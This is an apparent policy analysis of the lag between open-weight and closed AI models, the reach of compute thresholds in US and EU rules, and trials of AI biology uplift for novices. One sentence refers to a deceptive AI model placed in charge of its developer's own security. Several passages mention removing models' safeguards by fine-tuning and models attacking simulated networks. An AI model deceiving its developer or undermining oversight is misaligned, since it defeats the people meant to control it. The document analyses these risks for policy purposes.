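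Another method measures the lag on one benchmark at a time, as the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, such as 60%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. Across 17 benchmarks, this method put open-weight models in 2026 four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions the testers keep secret.

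The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a statistical method from school examinations. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the day before, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

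CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), focused on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert, and several simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines in which reaching the goal takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

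*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a public index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The table also includes two later tests of Z.ai's models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the leading open-weight model of June 2026. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports a lag on a separate hacking index.

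| Date | Source | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
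| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

### Why the figures disagree

The measured lag behind closed models depends heavily on whether the tests are public or private. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with 91%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

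Developers can train a model on a public test's questions by accident, when the questions appear in web text, or deliberately train it on very similar tasks. Both raise the model's score more than its ability on unfamiliar tasks. The tasks an attacker wants done are usually unfamiliar to the model, so private tests seem to be a better guide to risk than public ones.

Another part of the disagreement is over how closely an open-weight model has to match a closed one. Epoch AI uses a generous standard, under which an open-weight model has caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If its central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows from four months to six. The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year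 that Epoch AI finds for the best models since September 2024.

R1's lag also depends on the measure. R1 beat o1-preview on several benchmarks a little over four months after o1-preview's release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead averaged several benchmarks. By that measure R1 was still behind, and DeepSeek caught up only with an updated version in May 2025, after eight and a half months.

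For general ability in mid-2026, six to eight months looks like a better estimate of the lag than three or four. Raschka's estimate of two months is newer, but it describes one strong model on the day its weights came out. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

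Open-weight models also lag much further behind closed ones on some tests than on others. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on AISI's short hacking tasks, but on AISI's simulated networks it matched one nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 there. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

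Two assessments of Kimi K3 differ widely. Cloutier and colleagues report that it may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, though they still prefer Fable for their daily work. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control to run their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

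An average lag can therefore be wrong for a particular harm. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone first gave it access. An attacker targeting such a network may not care how far the model is behind the frontier.

Poor hosting can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often rent the model from a company that promises not to store data, and a bug in that company's software can lower the scores without anyone noticing. Poor hosting would therefore exaggerate the gap most on private tests. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, though, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

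### Why the next lag may be longer

These measurements give the age of the closed models that open-weight models have already matched. A regulator would rather know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, but nobody can measure that until an open-weight model matches it. If the gap is growing, these measurements will underestimate that lead.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open-weight models in AISI's study had caught up only with closed models from February or earlier. AISI warned that the lag it found, four to seven months, did not predict how soon others would repeat the April jumps.

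Most of the studies also compare only publicly available models, but developers may have stronger unreleased ones. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. If a closed model is finished 114 days before release and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the closed developer had the capability nearly eight months before the open-weight model came out. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

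The figure that matters depends on the threat. For an extremist who needs help from a model, the relevant period begins when the public gets access. The accident described earlier, in which a developer puts a deceptive model in charge of its own security, could happen months before any release. A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model to the public would not cover those months.

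It is unclear whether the lag is getting shorter. AISI's estimate for hacking fell to four to seven months, from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide language models into three eras and find that open-weight developers took half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the first leading closed model. But they count from the model that opens each era, so they mainly measure how quickly others copy a new kind of model, and three eras are few to infer a trend from. The comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months for hacking is also at the upper end of AISI's range, although the two used different tests.

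Epoch AI sees some reasons to expect the gap to widen over the next few years. American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Leading developers can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI is much less certain about the longer run, since Chinese companies may smuggle or rent chips and Chinese chipmakers may catch up.

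### Three stages of spread

A capability spreads from one large developer to everyone else in three stages, and a different group of people gains access at each.

1. Another well-funded developer builds a model that matches the leader's.
2. A developer publishes the weights of such a model, and anyone can rent a computer powerful enough to run it.
3. A comparable model becomes small enough to run on a home computer.

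Scores on Epoch AI's index give approximate dates for the first two. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro passed that score three months later, in November, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed it more than eight months after GPT-5's release, in April 2026.

At the first stage, the only new actor with the capability is another company that can afford large training runs. A government can find that company, and can regulate it if it operates within the government's jurisdiction. A rule with a suitable threshold can still cover every company that has the capability.

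In the second stage, anyone with a little money can use the capability. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' listed prices, against about $85 with Claude Opus. These models still need powerful machines. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a high-end graphics card for home use. Most users therefore depend on a company that runs the model or rents out the chips, and governments could in principle place duties on that company. But the company would have little information about what a customer was doing if the customer rented bare machines and loaded the weights privately.

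At the third stage, no company stands between the user and the model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models within a year or less. Its list of work on open-weight models through the end of October 2026 has no newer estimate, but its scores from May 2026 allow a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. The first closed model to reach about that level was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, eleven months earlier. A 35-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card.

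So a year still looks about right, though the uncertainty is wide. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151, which spans models from late 2024 to GPT-5. Compression reduces accuracy somewhat, and a home computer is slow at the long reasoning behind many recent gains.

Small models also evidently keep much more of a larger model's ability on easier tasks than on harder ones. Epoch AI lists the scores of the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 93% on a broad mathematics test, close to R1's 97%. It scored 49% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1, and 56% on harder competition mathematics, compared with 80% for R1. Capabilities that enable harms with a low performance ceiling, such as fraud, may therefore reach home computers soon after they first appear, while help with difficult laboratory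 science may take a good deal longer than the average suggests.

### The few companies that publish leading models

Anyone can use open-weight models, but only a few developers train ones that come near the frontier. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon trained nearly all the recent open-weight models in this comparison. The number of such developers may be growing, since CAISI noted in late 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

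These companies are well funded, though they have much less to spend than the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. But CAISI reports that investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, about ten times its value when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange that January. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, well below the $500 million threshold in California's law, so a revenue test can miss a company with plenty of money to train models.

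The second and third stages thus depend on decisions by a few companies' boards, and those decisions change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in 2024 calling open-source AI the path forward, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Baidu, by contrast, began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that outside security partners could evaluate it.

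If all of them stopped publishing, other large developers would still gain capabilities through distillation and cheaper training, but small groups would have to wait much longer. Instead of downloading an equivalent model within months, someone with $100,000 would need more than five years to afford a training run that now costs $100 million, with costs falling by a factor of 3.6 a year. A rule that bound every developer able to train such a model could therefore greatly slow the later stages of the spread, if it restricted publication and the home governments of all these companies enforced it.

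## Which developers the laws and bills reach

No law binds every developer able to train a leading model. The existing American statutes leave out most of the companies that publish the weights of leading models. The main reason is that training these models takes too little compute for the statutes to apply, not that the companies are Chinese.

### The rules so far

The table lists the main rules on advanced AI, along with the most detailed bill before the US Congress.

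| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless they rebut the presumption of systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports on new models and a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force |
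| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus an annual independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| US voluntary review | Closed American models with leading hacking scores | Testing before release | Operating |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | Reports, then audits, then continuous outside assessment | Before a House committee |

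According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. Only developers that also pass the revenue threshold must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers below the compute threshold have no duties under the law.

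The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, while officials check their claims. The aim is to learn enough to write better policy later. A duty to publish a plan probably stops a smaller share of the harm at covered developers (e in the earlier formula) than a duty to meet a fixed standard would.

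Illinois has gone further than the other two states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require an independent audit every year. Developers' safety frameworks must also address risks from using models internally (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), which matters for accidents that could happen before public release. The fines are small, though. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

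The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a wider reach than the amended one. According to JD Supra, it covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. It also treated a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, whatever its revenue. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the distillation clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

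The distillation clause would have been difficult to enforce, since a regulator would have had to prove whose outputs a developer had used. But without it, a company can train on a covered developer's outputs and have no duties under the state laws, as long as its own model stays below 10²⁶ FLOP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that the most ambitious bills across American states failed, and that the ones that passed mostly reflect what the industry already does.

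The European threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Maldonado points out that a developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

### What Washington has done and proposed

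The federal government's review of new models is voluntary and largely secret. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says the review is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says the exemption seems to cover Chinese open-weight models too, and attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a trade group for smaller technology companies.

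The exemption can treat two models from the same company differently. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, but in August 2026 the company planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. On MacCarthy's account, the newer model could avoid the review because anyone could download it. Yet open models seem to need the review more, since a developer can still repair or withdraw a closed model if the review misses a danger.

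The FRONTIER Act would make federal oversight compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
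- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the government.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. A licensed outside organisation must continuously assess whether its precautions are adequate.

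The bill covers open-weight models and lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which can require a new report. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties of this kind, and it specifically targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

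To rise above the lowest tier, a developer must pass the revenue test as well as the spending test. A company that has spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing therefore stays in the lowest tier, or in no tier if it hasn't trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless expects the spending test to catch companies that spend heavily but have modest revenue, and mentions Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up valued at $32 billion.

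Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires them to consider improvements in algorithms, but such improvements are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, when the first review of the thresholds would be due.

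LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senators have made less progress. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November election. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then released her own framework, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes as a set of principles for Congress.

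Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order the block, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue the order itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, but prefers Anthropic's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

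### How leading models compare with the thresholds

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, shows how a very capable model can fall below the American threshold. The model has about 3 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them to process each token. Engineers call these the active parameters. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × active parameters × training tokens

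The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this comes to about 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Training would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, but 10²⁶ FLOP only after about 160 trillion.

An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, gives some idea of which figure is more realistic. It has 32 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 30 trillion training tokens. Trained on the same number of tokens, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly double the European threshold but less than a fifth of the American one.

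This estimate leaves out most of the post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", and the FRONTIER Act would count that compute. But post-training would have to take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the estimate for pre-training, to bring the total to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is possible but seems unlikely.

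Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. As explained earlier, developers' own results tend to make open-weight models look better than they are. But a company that advertises such scores would find it awkward to tell European regulators that its model is much less capable than the best models.

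Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably closer to the thresholds than earlier open-weight models were. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for some of those earlier models, labels its confidence in each estimate, and lists the models' scores on its general capability index.

| Model | Access | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
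| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 141 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open-weight | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145 |
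| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |

All four open-weight models fall below even the European threshold. The EU's presumption covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scored 22 points higher. Kimi K2.5 also roughly matched Grok 4, apparently with about 1/90 of the compute. Compute seems to be a poor guide to capability for models from different developers and different years.

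The estimates are uncertain enough to change some of these results. If Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is too low by half, the true value is about 10²⁶, the American threshold. Kimi K2.5 would pass the European threshold if its true compute were 1.7 times the estimate. It would reach 10²⁶ only if its true compute were 17 times the estimate, so the finding that the American state laws do not reach the open-weight models of 2025 is fairly secure.

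### Why a developer may be uncovered

Low training compute is the most important reason a developer falls outside the American laws, because it exempts the company wherever it is based. If the estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro is about right, Moonshot would have no duties for that model under the three state laws even if it moved to San Francisco. The exemption matters a great deal for help with hacking or biology, which models trained with less compute can also provide, and little for dangers that only enormous training runs can create.

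Once a developer passes the compute threshold, low revenue exempts it from only some of the duties. Z.ai earns too little for California's stricter tier. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test, but for the act to cover it, it would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI development and trained a much larger model than GLM-4.7.

An explicit exemption can leave out even the most capable models. The voluntary review exempts open-weight models, and legislators could remove that exemption without changing any threshold.

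A law may cover a foreign developer but be hard to enforce against it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it could apply to a Chinese company with customers in New York. The FRONTIER Act likewise covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce. But if the company has no staff or assets in the United States, the authorities may struggle to collect a fine or inspect its records, and their main leverage is the company's access to American customers.

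The remaining way to escape is to modify someone else's model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn that people who fine-tune a model can add dangerous capabilities or remove its safeguards, which can defeat rules on the original developer. These downstream developers are numerous and varied, so regulating all of them directly would be difficult and could discourage useful work. According to the paper, governments will probably need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification, and may also need rules for downstream developers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

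Existing rules only partly cover people who modify another developer's model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than anyone needs to remove a model's safeguards. Under the New York governor's approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, an original developer that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may explain the limits of what it knows.

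The FRONTIER Act is less clear about which developers it covers. It counts the compute for the original training run as well as any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". One reading would make anyone who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP a frontier developer, including a student with a downloaded copy, and officials could not supervise that many people. Another would count only compute that the same company paid for, and so would cover almost no downstream developers.

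### The worry that thresholds cover too much

Critics also object that fixed thresholds will cover too many developers. The main evidence is Epoch AI's projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Maldonado describes the result as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

A lower compute threshold reaches smaller developers sooner. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 passed that figure in 2023, and training has become cheaper since. New York's original law paired 10²⁶ FLOP with a compute cost of $100 million. If those figures correspond, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

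But the 200 models could come from fewer than 200 companies, since one developer may release several large models a year. The American state laws also reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, so the number of developers with those duties should grow much more slowly than the number of models. The objection is stronger in Europe, where passing the compute threshold alone creates the presumption, although developers can rebut it and the Commission can raise the threshold.

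Fixed compute thresholds can cover too much and too little at the same time. By 2030, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations might apply to dozens of ordinary commercial models while missing a smaller one that performs as well as today's best. Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork but miss more of the smaller models, and lowering it would do the opposite. Neither change can separate dangerous models from harmless ones trained with the same amount of compute, so a regulator would also have to test what the models can do.

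### Reaching published weights through other companies

MacCarthy wants compulsory safety assessments for both open-weight and closed models, and a ban on any model that fails. The government would enforce the ban through companies within its reach: platforms such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computers to run them. Foreign developers would have to comply to sell in the American market.

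MacCarthy quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who replies that published weights spread around the world "in minutes". A ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers from using a model while malicious users abroad downloaded it. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and child abuse images without expecting perfect obedience, and that pushing a model underground would make it harder to find and less attractive to ordinary users.

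Peng is right that nobody can recall the weights. At four bits per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over three hours. A few people with copies can supply everyone else after the official download page closes.

Most people with a copy of a banned model's weights would still have to rent chips to run it. If all the large American cloud providers refused to run the model, an amateur without much money would lose the easiest way to use it. But a criminal group could rent machines in another country, or load the weights on a rented machine without the provider noticing. The ban would also lose much of its effect once a comparable model could run at home. By the earlier estimate, that happens about a year after a closed model first reaches the same capability.

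Enforcement through hosts and cloud providers can reduce and delay misuse of the largest open-weight models. It would do more against additive harms than against a biological attack, which one determined group with its own computers may be able to carry out. It could also burden thousands of legitimate users who have no equally cheap alternative.

Market access gives the US government leverage before a model is published, when it can still prevent the release. A Chinese developer that earns money from American customers might accept a safety test to keep them. One that publishes weights mainly to build its reputation, or that sells mostly at home, has less reason to accept. MacCarthy acknowledges that companies and facilities outside American jurisdiction are the main difficulty, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks. The US also has little standing to ask for such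 cooperation while it exempts its own open-weight models.

Testing open-weight models can be worthwhile even though users can strip out the safeguards afterwards, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves before measuring what the model can do. Such a test would estimate the danger from the version that attackers will use, and the developer could use the result to decide whether to publish the weights at all. MacCarthy gives a different reply to people who doubt the value of testing, which is that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models. That comparison is only partly convincing, since a closed developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or cancel an account.

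### Making the leaders wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a leading developer that trains a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

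A single wait is much shorter than open-weight developers' lag of six to eight months in general ability, so it would not let them catch up, but repeated waits could. If a leader with a six-month lead stopped all progress for 90 days twice a year while its followers continued, it would lose its lead in about a year.

The actual delay should be much smaller, because staff could continue their research with older models. If a company worked at three-quarters of its usual speed during each wait, it would lose about 45 days of progress a year to two 90-day waits, and a six-month lead would last four years. Followers that depend on distillation would also slow down somewhat. The proposal becomes riskier as AI does more of the research, because an older model is then a poorer substitute for the new one.

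The wait is intended mainly for the danger of AI that builds ever stronger successors, which few uncovered developers have the compute to create. It would do little about an extremist who uses a model the public can already download. Restricting public access matters more for that threat, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could restrict it temporarily. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Back to back, they could last about four and a half months, near the lower end of AISI's four-to-seven-month lag for hacking. The Secretary could renew the final order on a new finding, but the benefit would shrink once attackers could download an equally capable model.

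Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term refers to regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their competitors. This is a weak objection to waits and audits that apply only to the largest developers, because the direct burden falls on those companies and not on their smaller rivals.

The objection is stronger when large developers want to extend the same duties to smaller ones, or to restrict the open-weight models that compete with their paid services. Capture can also mean weak rules for the large companies themselves. Anthropic's leaked draft would override stronger state requirements while letting evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess. A covered developer would benefit from a cheap, undemanding audit even if no smaller company had to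 pay for one.

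## Controlled tests of what small actors gain from open-weight models

Most of the companies that release leading open-weight models fall outside the American laws, so those laws do little about an attacker who downloads one. How much this matters depends on how much the model adds to the attacker's abilities. Biology is the most important case to test, because one successful attack could be catastrophic.

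Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more people can do with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

### Who might misuse biology

Uplift varies with the attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, can bypass checks that would stop an outsider, so a model's refusals are less useful against them. States gain least in relative terms because they already have experts, although a small improvement could still matter a great deal in a well-equipped programme.

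Open-weight models probably help lone actors and small groups most, since they can't train their own. Most controlled tests so far have recruited people similar to the least skilled of these attackers.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Each participant worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

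The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have raised the chance of success a little or even lowered it slightly, but they probably didn't triple it.

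The trial was too small to support strong conclusions about the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' experience may also help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show good technique. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

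In a later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute more of the failure to the models. They re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had also ordered wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

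If all 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, bad advice seems to explain a good part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

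### Novices at a computer

Uplift was much larger in tests that needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little over threefold. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The models, again from mid-2025, included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

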